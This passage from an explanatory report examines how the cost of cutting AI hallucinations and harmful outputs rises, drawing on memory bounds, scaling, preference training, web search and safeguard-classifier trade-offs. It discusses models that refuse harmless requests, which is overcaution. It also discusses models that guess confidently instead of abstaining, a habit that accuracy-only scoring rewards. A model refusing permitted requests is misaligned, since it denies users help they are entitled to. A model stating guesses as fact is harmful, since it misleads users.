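Collecting more text has the same problem. If facts appear in the text in proportion to how often users ask about them, then with 10 million mentions, about 33% of questions are about facts that the text never states. That share falls to 22% with 100 million mentions and 12% with a billion.

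The result depends on how often users ask about each fact. If they asked about all billion facts equally often, each additional million memorised facts would cover the same share of questions, and absolute returns would not diminish.

### Memory needed to reject false claims

A model can also get a fact wrong after seeing it in training, because it has limited room to store facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a simple form of this problem. The training data includes every true fact, and everything else counts as false. The model must distinguish the facts from a far larger number of plausible false claims. The facts have no pattern, so the model can only store them.

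Computer scientists know the same task from Bloom filters, which are compact records of which items belong to a list. A Bloom filter never rejects an item on the list but sometimes accepts one that is not. If the model must likewise accept every true fact, and false claims vastly outnumber true ones, the minimum memory is:

bits per fact = log₂(1/ε)

where ε is the share of false claims that the model accepts. This comes to 3.3 bits per fact at 10%, 6.6 bits at 1% and 10 bits at 0.1%. Every halving of ε costs one more bit per fact, so proportional returns are constant, but each additional bit removes half as many errors as the one before.

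Each halving takes one more bit per fact, or a billion more bits for a billion facts. The small networks that Guo and Li trained from scratch stored about 2 bits in each of their parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At that rate, each halving would take about 500 million more parameters. Guo and Li also taught new facts to an existing model through an adapter, a small set of added parameters trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, so each halving would take about 4 to 6 billion more parameters. The experiments used only 10,000 to about 15,000 facts, so these figures show how much the two methods differ but don't estimate how many parameters a real model would need.

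The rate ε is the share of false claims that a model accepts, which differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that accepts 1% of false claims and checks all 365 possible birthdays for one person will accept the right date and, on average, between three and four wrong ones. Questions with many plausible wrong answers therefore need a much smaller ε. In this theoretical model, a system with finite memory can reach an ε of zero only by rejecting every claim, including the true ones.

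A system can save memory by failing to recognise some true facts. Guo and Li's formula gives the following limits for a memory of 6.6 bits per fact:

| True facts accepted | Lowest possible share of false claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.42% |
| 80% | 0.17% |
| 70% | 0.06% |

Giving up each further tenth of the true facts cuts the remaining false acceptances by more than half, but the absolute gain shrinks from 0.58 points to 0.25 and then 0.11. No design could do better with that memory. The trade-off was less favourable on SimpleQA, where removing the last errors through abstention would have meant giving up far more correct answers.

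A developer also cannot always move down the table by setting a higher confidence cutoff. Guo and Li show that, under the usual training penalty for misplaced confidence, a model uses memory most efficiently by giving all facts and some false claims the same high confidence, so any cutoff that removes those false claims also removes all the facts.

Their experiments showed a similar but less extreme pattern. They trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. The networks stored only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. An existing language model that was taught 13-digit numbers came within 14% to 22% of the minimum, and it did no better on real book numbers, where its earlier training might have helped.

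*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same trade-off in a different way and adds that a model must also learn rules, such as how family relations combine, which take up memory that could have held facts. Developers who add training data to improve reasoning may therefore leave less room for rare facts unless they also make the model larger.

### Memory needed to recall the right answer

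Most users ask a question instead of presenting a claim for the model to check. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study a model that must choose among *K* equally likely answers to each question. Storing one answer perfectly takes log₂*K* bits, or 3.32 bits for ten possible answers. With less memory per fact, the model must get some answers wrong even though it saw all of them in training. If it recalls a share *D* of these answers wrongly, the minimum memory is:

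bits per fact = log₂*K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1)

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂*D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). The two subtracted terms are the memory that the model saves by tolerating errors.

With ten possible answers, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% takes 0.34 more bits per fact, or about 0.07 bits per percentage point. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% takes 0.05 bits, or about 0.10 bits per percentage point. The number of bits needed per error removed therefore rises slowly as the error rate falls, although each halving takes fewer bits. Perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, whereas Guo and Li found that no finite number of bits is enough to reject false claims perfectly. Much of the difference comes from the task, because Wang and colleagues assume that the model needs no memory to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it cannot.

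The model can only guess at questions it never saw in training, and with ten possible answers it guesses wrong 90% of the time. Its overall error rate combines these wrong guesses with faulty recall of what it did see. If the model stores only as many facts as fit in its memory, adding more training facts eventually stops helping unless its memory also grows. Its recall of earlier facts gets worse if it instead attempts to store them all.

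Wang and colleagues tested these predictions by teaching invented facts to existing models. Each fact linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They varied the number of facts and the rank of the adapter, a setting to which the adapter's number of trainable parameters is proportional. The error rates on facts that the model Qwen3-8B had just been taught were:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
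|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

With 2,048 facts, the first fourfold increase in adapter size removed 7.1 points of error. The second removed only 1.7, although it added four times as many parameters as the first. With 28,672 facts, the first increase removed 2.2 points and the second removed 15. In these tests, returns diminished only once most of the facts fit in the adapter. A developer who stopped after the first increase with 28,672 facts would have wrongly concluded that enlarging the adapter hardly helped.

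A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was taught 2,048 facts answered 5.2% of direct questions wrong, but 19.6% of paraphrased ones. Correcting the answer to one phrasing may therefore leave many errors on other phrasings, in which case correcting each fact takes more work than a test on the original phrasing suggests.

Answers took less memory to store when many of them followed from the same facts. The error rate was 44.7% when 8,192 questions depended on 8,192 unrelated facts, but 9.1% when the same number of questions followed from only 820 facts. The experiments cover only this kind of memory failure, not errors from contradictory sources or outdated knowledge, and adapter rank is only a rough stand-in for the memory in the formula.

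### Harmful outputs and the faults that testing misses

These formulas describe the storage of facts, so they do not apply directly to harmful outputs. Another reason to expect rising costs is that testing finds the frequent faults first, a point from research on the reliability of ordinary software (Adams 1984; Littlewood and Strigini 1993). For a chatbot, a fault could be a type of request that leads it to give dangerous help.

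Suppose developers run *n* random test conversations and perfectly repair every fault that appears. If *p* is the share of conversations in which a given fault appears, the expected failure rate after testing is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all the original faults.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 faults that each appear in 1 in 1,000 conversations, 100 that appear in 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 that appear in 1 in 100,000. Each group contributes one percentage point, for a total failure rate of 3%:

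| Test conversations | Expected failure rate | Faults repaired so far | Failures prevented per million conversations by each new repair, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 26 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 168 | 69 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 742 | 16 |

Each row takes ten times as much testing as the one above it, and each new repair prevents about a quarter as many failures. Halving the failure rate also takes progressively more testing. The first halving, from 3% to 1.5%, takes about 6,000 test conversations, the second takes 28,000 more, and the third another 65,000. After that, the number levels off at about 69,000 per halving, but only because the example contains no fault rarer than 1 in 100,000. A real product may have faults at every frequency, in which case the number would keep rising.

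Repairing a language model differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct one line without affecting the rest of the program. Further training changes parameters that the model uses for many kinds of request, so fixing one fault can affect others. One repair may remove hundreds of related faults, including rare ones that no test had found, and costs would then rise more slowly than in the table. A repair may also bring back an old fault or make the model refuse acceptable requests.

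Side effects matter more as the remaining faults get rarer. In the last row, an average repair prevents 16 failures per million conversations. If it also creates a fault that appears once in 63,000 conversations, the gain disappears. The same side effect would cancel only about 6% of the benefit of an average repair in the first row. Even if side effects stay the same size, further repairs of this kind can eventually stop reducing the overall failure rate.

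The table also applies only if tests resemble real use and someone notices every failure. People who want dangerous help can search for a fault that ordinary users would almost never trigger and share it with others, which makes a rare fault common. Developers also search for such faults deliberately, so they can find some with far fewer conversations than random testing would need.

### Claims that hallucination cannot be eliminated

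Some researchers go further and argue that no amount of spending could eliminate hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use diagonalization in one proof. They list every possible model and question. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once.

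The proof is valid for this set of truths, which was made up to defeat the models, so it doesn't show that models must fail on the birthdays or court rulings people ask about. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model fails on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof assigns question *k* to the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so it again guarantees only one failure per model. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model would repair the proof, but the truths would still be artificial.

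Another of their arguments uses a real problem, which is deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. A language model forced to answer yes or no to all such questions must therefore be wrong on infinitely many of them. This conclusion depends on forcing an answer, because a model that says it doesn't know makes no false statement.

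In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders competing to influence its answer. He lists four desirable properties of an answer: it reports the parts' knowledge truthfully, expresses no more confidence than they support, draws on every relevant part, and is the best available. No method of combining the parts can satisfy all four when they compete over a fact they all hold.

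This result is narrower than the title suggests. Karpowicz says it does not prove that every model or every query must fail. He also says an overconfident answer can still be correct. In one of his examples, about trade talks, the model could reply that the two countries were negotiating but that it has no information about the outcome. He counts this as a sacrifice because users may find the reply unsatisfying, but it contains nothing false.

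Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers can answer what these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It answers few questions, but it never hallucinates if the database is correct.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that for sufficiently rich systems of formal mathematics, no program can always finish and correctly answer "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted. This limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition alone, which has a procedure that settles every question. Imamura says that the theorem does not estimate how often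 real models hallucinate.

### What the limits imply about cost

A theorem that guarantees at least one error does not set a minimum error rate. The diagonal argument is consistent with a chatbot that gives one wrong answer in a trillion and with one that is wrong half the time. A developer therefore cannot use such a theorem to predict whether halving the error rate again will cost $1 million or $100 million, or whether improvement is about to stop.

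Mohsin and colleagues claim that learning *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε requires at least on the order of *m*/ε² examples, so halving the error rate would require four times as much data. But the proof relies on a result about how many examples are sufficient, which cannot show how many are necessary. If every example states one of the facts correctly and all facts are equally likely to appear, about *m* ln(*m*/*q*) examples are enough to include every fact with probability 1 − *q*. A learner that remembers them all then makes no errors. Learning rare facts still requires a lot of data because they seldom appear in it, as in the Zipf example.

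The bounds on singletons and memory are more informative because they give the amount of training data or the number of bits required. They also show why abstention takes resources. A model that guesses a birthday it never saw is right once in 365 times, so declining to answer would lose almost no correct answers if the model could identify exactly which birthdays it lacked. Guo and Li's result implies that identifying them takes memory. With too little memory, the model either accepts some false dates or abstains on some birthdays it did learn. Test scoring adds a practical obstacle, since a developer judged on accuracy alone has little reason to spend resources on abstention.

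Guo and Li note that a model with an external store of documents is no longer limited by its own memory. The developer pays for each search instead, and searching for an obscure birthday need not cost more than searching for a famous one. In the Zipf example, a model that had memorised 100 million facts would need to search for only 11% of questions, and would not need to store the other 900 million facts. At 2.5 cents per search, the price used in *VEX-Bench*, answering a million questions a day would cost about $2,700 a day in searches, compared with $25,000 if the model searched every time.

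The saving depends on the system searching when it needs to and finding a correct page. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not help a model count letters, and that accuracy-based tests still reward guessing when a search finds nothing. Search can therefore keep the cost of getting rare facts right from rising steeply, but only for facts that are written somewhere the system can find.

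## Experiments on factual accuracy

The memory formulas imply that a larger model should get more facts right and that search should help most with rare ones. Experiments can measure by how much. The experimenter changes one input, such as the number of parameters or access to a search engine, and compares the error rates. If the input grows from *x*₁ to *x*₂ and the error rate falls from *e*₁ to *e*₂, the relative reduction per doubling of the input is:

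1 − (*e*₂/*e*₁)^(1/*d*), where *d* = log₂(*x*₂/*x*₁)

Here *d* is the number of doublings. If a fourfold increase cuts the error rate from 40% to 10%, *d* is 2 and each doubling halves the error rate. Measuring the reduction per doubling makes steps of different sizes comparable. But each doubling adds twice as much of the input as the one before, so even if every doubling gives the same relative reduction, each one costs the developer more than the last.

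### Larger models

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared six models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers from memory, with reasoning switched off. Some prompts asked for biographies, others covered 401 open topics, and a third group concerned subjects that people had raised in real conversations with chatbots. An automatic checker based on Claude then looked for evidence for each claim in web pages. The table gives the share of claims without support, with the relative change per doubling since the row above in brackets:

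| Parameters | Biographies | Open topics | Subjects from real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 91.3% | 62.9% | 83.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 86.6% (−3%) | 48.3% (−16%) | 72.6% (−9%) |
| 4 billion | 71.9% (−14%) | 40.7% (−13%) | 66.9% (−6%) |
| 8 billion | 52.5% (−27%) | 35.0% (−14%) | 64.2% (−4%) |
| 14 billion | 32.8% (−44%) | 31.3% (−13%) | 57.7% (−12%) |
| 32 billion | 34.9% (+5%) | 24.8% (−18%) | 62.9% (+8%) |

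On the open topics, each doubling of model size removed between 13% and 18% of the errors, and the curve does not flatten within this range of sizes. At the average of 15% per doubling, each halving of the error rate takes about 4.3 doublings, or a model 19 times as large. Computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so each halving also multiplies the running cost by about 19. Returns on spending therefore diminish even as a proportion of the errors left. They diminish faster in absolute terms. The step from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters removed about 13 percentage points of error per billion parameters added, while the step from 14 to 32 billion removed 0.4.

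On biographies, the gains from increasing model size grew before they stopped. Doubling the number of parameters removed 3% of the errors among the smallest models and the equivalent of 44% between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they taught models invented facts, since extra memory did little until most of the facts fit. A developer extrapolating from the smallest models might have concluded that size hardly matters, while one extrapolating from the step between 8 and 14 billion parameters would have predicted an error rate of about 16% at 32 billion, less than half the rate that Chakrabarti measured.

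Increasing model size reduced errors least on the subjects from real chats. Each doubling in size cut errors by an average of 5% over the whole range, and the largest model did worse than the second-largest. At that rate, halving the errors would take about 14 doublings, or a model some 17,000 times as large, which would be too large to run as a product.

In three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, size again helped least with the subjects from chats. Each doubling in size reduced errors on biographies by 22% between the first two models and by 38% between the last two. The reductions were 10% and 12% on open topics, and 7% and 8% on the subjects from chats. Among these three models, the benefit of doubling depended more on what people asked about than on the model's starting size. In the Qwen3 models, the benefit for biographies depended heavily on starting size as well.

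These experiments compare finished models, which may differ in training as well as size. The checker may also account for part of the plateau. If it misses the evidence for some true claims, it will wrongly flag them however much the model improves.

### Errors later in an answer

The averages hide a difference between the beginning and the end of an answer. Chakrabarti estimated the error rate at the start of the answers and the relative rise by the end. On the open topics, the two estimates together give approximately these rates:

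| Parameters | Errors at the start | Errors at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 17 |

Chakrabarti concludes that errors compound faster in larger models. This holds for the relative rise in error rate from the start of an answer to its end, which was 14% in the smallest model and 153% in the largest. In percentage points, however, the rise was greatest in the 4-billion-parameter model, and the largest model made the fewest errors at both the start and the end.

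A relative rise is also a poor measure when the starting rate is high. In the paper's most striking comparison, the relative rise on biographies was 39 times as large for the 32-billion model as for the 1.7-billion model. But the smaller model was wrong 90% of the time at the start, so its error rate could have risen by at most 11% in relative terms, even if everything later in the answer was wrong.

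Across the six models, each doubling in size removed about 26% of the errors at the start of an answer but only 15% of those at the end. A developer who tests models on short answers will therefore overestimate how much a larger model reduces errors in long reports.

One explanation is that a wrong claim leads to more wrong claims, because a model generates each sentence from the text it has already produced. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was wrong about half the time when it followed a wrong claim and 29% of the time when it followed a correct one. In the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. But neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so they could be wrong together without one causing the other. The pattern held when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed correct and wrong claims. This restriction controls for the difficulty of the whole topic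 but not of each passage.

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one as it wrote. For each possible next token *x*, their disagreement is:

δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *q*(*x*)

where *p* is the model's probability for the token and *q* the stronger model's. The average squared disagreement has two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The first part reflects how far the model is from the stronger one overall, and the second reflects how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the possible tokens. As model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the second part grew from 31% to 49% of the total. Chakrabarti then adjusted the models' probabilities after the first wrong claim, which lowered the variance without changing the average. In the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell by between 35% and 74% across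 six models from three families, while the answers stayed almost the same length.

This supports the idea that early errors cause some of the later ones, but a developer could not expect to gain that much in a product. The method needs a stronger model running alongside the weaker one, and a developer with the stronger model could let it answer instead. The reductions also come from the best of several settings for each model. People had not yet spot-checked Chakrabarti's automatic verdicts on claims, and the experiment covers only English answers from memory.

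The later errors are also harder to detect. A common method, semantic entropy, samples several answers from a model and measures how much their meanings differ. In four Qwen3 models, its signal was 28% to 34% weaker for errors that directly followed another error, and these were almost four times as common as first errors. In the remedy Kalai and colleagues tested, a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This depends on a similar signal, so it may catch a smaller share of the errors in long answers than it did on short questions.

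### Training models to prefer true answers

Developers can also improve accuracy without enlarging the model. In preference training, they show the model pairs of responses and adjust it to make the preferred one more likely. People sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one, so this training can teach a model to make false statements. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested a correction for this problem on seven small open models in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*.

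They started from about 80,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or not. If the preferred response was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two. They also generated false versions of correct answers and balanced the mixture, which left 45,000 pairs. For each pair, the training calculates how far the model has moved towards the preferred response:

*m* = log(*p*₁/*p*₂) − log(*r*₁/*r*₂)

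Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and the rejected response, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the probabilities before training. The training then minimizes:

loss = −log σ(β(*m* − λΔ))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. Δ is 1 when the preferred response is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0, this is ordinary preference training. With a large λ, the model has to move much further towards the true response before the loss becomes small. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a λ of 100 and found diminishing returns above it. This may be because the formula caps a pair's influence on the model, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to *m*, at β, however large λ becomes.

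GPT-4o-mini also graded the results. The table shows the share of responses to which it gave less than 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy, first on prompts from the same collection as the training data and then on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts:

| Model | Before | Ordinary preference training | Factuality-aware training | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, factuality-aware training |
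|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary preference training raised the error rate in five of the seven models on the first set of prompts, and in six on AlpacaEval. A developer can therefore pay for post-training that makes a model less accurate. Factuality-aware training brought the rate below its starting point in every model except Gemma-2-2B. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B both started at 7.2%, but the training eliminated 89% of one model's errors and 6% of the other's, so the starting rate did not predict how much the training helped.

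Factuality-aware training helped much less on other prompts. Averaged over the seven models, it cut the error rate by 47% on the first set and by 10% on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-8B's errors fell by four-fifths on the first set but rose on AlpacaEval. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B chose wrong answers 41.5% of the time, down from 50%, a relative reduction of 17%.

The grading may explain part of the difference. The same model labelled the training data and graded the answers, so training could have taught the models to score well with that grader. The grader's factuality scores also reflected whether answers were harmful. When one user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the grader gave a compliant answer 1 out of 10, partly because it promoted illegal acts, and gave a refusal 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucinations may therefore be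 a fall in harmful outputs, which the first set of prompts evidently tested too.

Helpfulness did not fall overall. On the first set, the average score rose from 6.3 to 7.4 out of 10, and on AlpacaEval it stayed at 8.2. Qwen3-8B again did worse on AlpacaEval, where its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the retrained model's answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise but do not report how long those answers are. Shorter answers with fewer claims could therefore account for some of the improvement.

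The training took little compute. It used at most four graphics processors at a time and went through the data three times, though the paper does not state how many hours it took. Labelling both responses in 80,000 pairs takes 160,000 judgements, which would cost about $600 at the 0.4 cents per request that *MUCH* reported. At the $7.50 that Niwa and colleagues paid for a human judgement, the same labels would cost $1.2 million.

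Chaduvula and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on a quarter, half and all of the pairs, and measured error rates of 5.0%, 1.2% and 1.2%. The first doubling of the data cut the error rate by 76%, and the second brought no measured improvement. The test was too small to establish that more data had stopped helping. All the error rates on this set are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test responses, so a rate of 1.2% would mean six errors. With six errors in 500 responses, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 2.6%, so the second doubling may have halved the true error rate without changing the measured one.

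Combining two measures did not always bring diminishing returns. In Llama-3-8B, ordinary preference training gave an error rate of 29.0%. Swapping the mislabelled pairs lowered it to 26.0%, raising λ without swapping lowered it to 23.4%, and doing both lowered it to 15.4%. Raising λ removed 19% of the errors by itself and 41% of those that remained after swapping, probably because a strong preference for true answers works better when the data do not contradict it. In Gemma-2-9B, however, swapping alone did slightly better than both together.

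### Web search

Models cannot learn every rare fact in training, but they can search for those they lack. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of search on difficult conversations. They collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim.

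Outside programming, an automatic judge extracted claims from the answers, searched for the cited sources and read them in full. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not support the claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of these three non-programming fields and checked up to five claims per answer. In programming, they counted answers that used nonexistent software packages or functions, so the programming rates are shares of responses.

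The questions in *HalluHard* are much harder than those in older tests. Without web search, models from the GPT-5 family had error rates of around 1% on LongFact, an earlier test of long answers. On *HalluHard*, the standard GPT-5 model without reasoning had an error rate of 72%. With search, GPT-5 reached 95% accuracy on SimpleQA. About 3% of that test's reference answers are wrong, so there is little room left to measure further improvement. The rates on *HalluHard* do not reflect ordinary use.

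Fan and colleagues ran two leading models with and without search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, without and with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8%, 33.0% | 33.5%, 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0%, 29.6% | 75.3%, 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6%, 29.2% | 74.0%, 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7%, 29.0% | 32.2%, 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0%, 30.2% | 53.8%, 38.2% |

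Search halved Claude's average error rate. In Chakrabarti's experiment, halving the error rate on open topics required a model 19 times as large. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that search is the cheaper way to reduce errors on obscure facts. Search also lowered Claude's error rate more than a new generation of models lowered OpenAI's. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, had an average error rate 18% lower with reasoning off in both.

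The benefit of search depended heavily on the field. Search cut Claude's errors by about two-thirds on research papers and medical guidelines, and by a quarter on legal cases. It did not help Claude with programming or GPT-5.2 with legal cases, where the measured error rates rose by amounts small enough to be chance. If a system makes one search per claim at the 2.5 cents that *VEX-Bench* assumed, each error Claude avoids costs about 5 cents on research papers and 21 cents on legal cases. Searches can cost far less. Fan and colleagues' judge checked about 120 claims using searches that cost only 11 cents in total, although the model that read the results cost more. Regardless of price, the same number of searches prevented more than four times as many of Claude's errors on research papers as on legal cases.

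Since search was either on or off, the experiment cannot show whether a second or third search per claim would keep reducing errors. It does show which errors were left. For research papers, Fan and colleagues separated citations that were wrong from citations that did not support the claim. A claim could have both faults:

| Model | Wrong citation | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
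| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong citations in both models. It removed 65% of the unsupported content in Claude's answers but only 30% in GPT-5.2's. Claude's unsupported content still fell by more percentage points than its wrong citations did, because it was much more common to begin with. After the search, nearly every remaining error was a claim that the cited source did not support, so a user who checks only that a paper exists would miss most of them.

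Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the many papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. The models therefore cited papers whose details they could not check. Claude relied more on encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 more on research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between the two models. More spending may reduce these errors, because a system that opens and reads the whole source can compare it with the claim. The cost per claim would then rise with the length of the documents.

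The judge is less reliable on content than on citations, agreeing with the consensus of two human annotators on 88% of content judgements and 97% of citations. The annotators agreed with each other on 93% of the content judgements, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. They checked just over 120 claims from 10 answers, which took them around 10 hours.

Errors also became more common in later turns of a conversation, except in programming, where the questions grew narrower. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, much as Chakrabarti found within single answers. Repetition accounts for only some of the rise. In conversations about research papers, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 20% of the wrong citations from its first turn, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%.

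### Longer reasoning

Fan and colleagues also varied the reasoning setting of two models on legal cases, without search. Out of a maximum of 1,500 claims, the judge extracted more as the setting rose:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Claims extracted | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1,267 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 1,449 | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1,472 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 1,477 | 25.7% |
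| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 1,184 | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1,389 | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 1,454 | 44.8% |

Going from no reasoning to low reasoning removed 38% of GPT-5.2's errors, and going from low to high removed another 11%. Its error rate rose at the medium setting, but this may be chance, since all these claims come from 100 conversations. Claude's error rate barely changed between low and high. Both curves flatten, but the paper does not give the number of tokens used at each setting, so it is impossible to calculate the reduction per doubling of tokens.

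Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models write longer, more detailed answers, which give them more chances to make mistakes. This explains why a user may see more errors, but it does not by itself explain why the share of wrong claims stays the same. Between the low and the high setting, the number of wrong claims in Claude's sample rose from about 547 to 651, and the number of correct ones from about 637 to 803. The extra claims were wrong slightly less often than those at the low setting. The extra computation gave more correct information to users who wanted a thorough answer, but it left those who needed an answer without mistakes worse off.

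Reasoning helped much less on average across all four fields than it did for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. It reduced the error rate from 71.8% to 64.8% in GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% in GPT-5.2, or by roughly a tenth. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. *HalluWorld* (2026), a test that compares models' statements with a reference world, shows a similar effect in newer models. On its hardest cases, the versions marked "T", apparently for thinking, had error rates of 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 19.5% and 20.0% for the versions without it. OpenAI's older o3 had the lowest rate, at 15.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5. The cases were chosen because several models failed on them, so this ranking may not hold for easier ones.

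The small gains fit the theory, since a model cannot deduce an arbitrary fact it never stored. In GPT-5.2, reasoning removed 28% of the errors on legal cases, where a model can work through a rule step by step, but only 5% on research papers and none on medical guidelines.

Reasoning can also reduce errors by making a model abstain more. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure real things, such as paintings by little-known artists, and some about things the researchers had invented. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often, especially on the obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. All the models declined questions about invented paintings and papers more readily than questions about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains some information about obscure real items, enough to prompt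 a guess but often too little to make it correct. Unlike declining a question about an invented painting, abstaining on these questions loses some correct answers, because the guess is sometimes right.

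## Experiments on harmful outputs and needless refusals

Declining to answer prevents harmful outputs as well as factual errors, so experiments on harm have to measure both how often a system gives a harmful answer and how often it refuses a harmless request. If a study reports only harmful answers, readers cannot tell whether the system became better at recognising harm or just refused more.

### The trade-off curve

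A safeguard classifier scores each request for how harmful it appears, and the system blocks every request that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The trade-off curve plots the share of harmful requests blocked against the share of harmless requests blocked at every possible threshold. A developer can move along the curve at no expense by changing the threshold, but needs a better classifier to block fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through.

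Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the classifier blocks a share *c* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then:

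harmless requests blocked per harmful request blocked = *f*(1 − π) / (*c*π)

This ratio is an average over everything the classifier blocks. The marginal cost of a stricter threshold can be far higher. The table below is an illustration, which assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width:

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per million | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one |
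|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16% | 1,600 | |
| 95% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 670 |
| 97.5% | 1.2% | 11,900 | 2,800 |
| 98.75% | 2.4% | 23,900 | 9,600 |

The number of harmful requests that get through halves with each row. The three halvings block about 3,400, 6,900 and 12,000 additional harmless requests per million, so returns diminish even when measured against the harm that remains. A developer who looked only at the average of 53 would greatly underestimate how many more harmless requests are blocked by moving from 95% to 97.5%.

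### Safeguard classifiers

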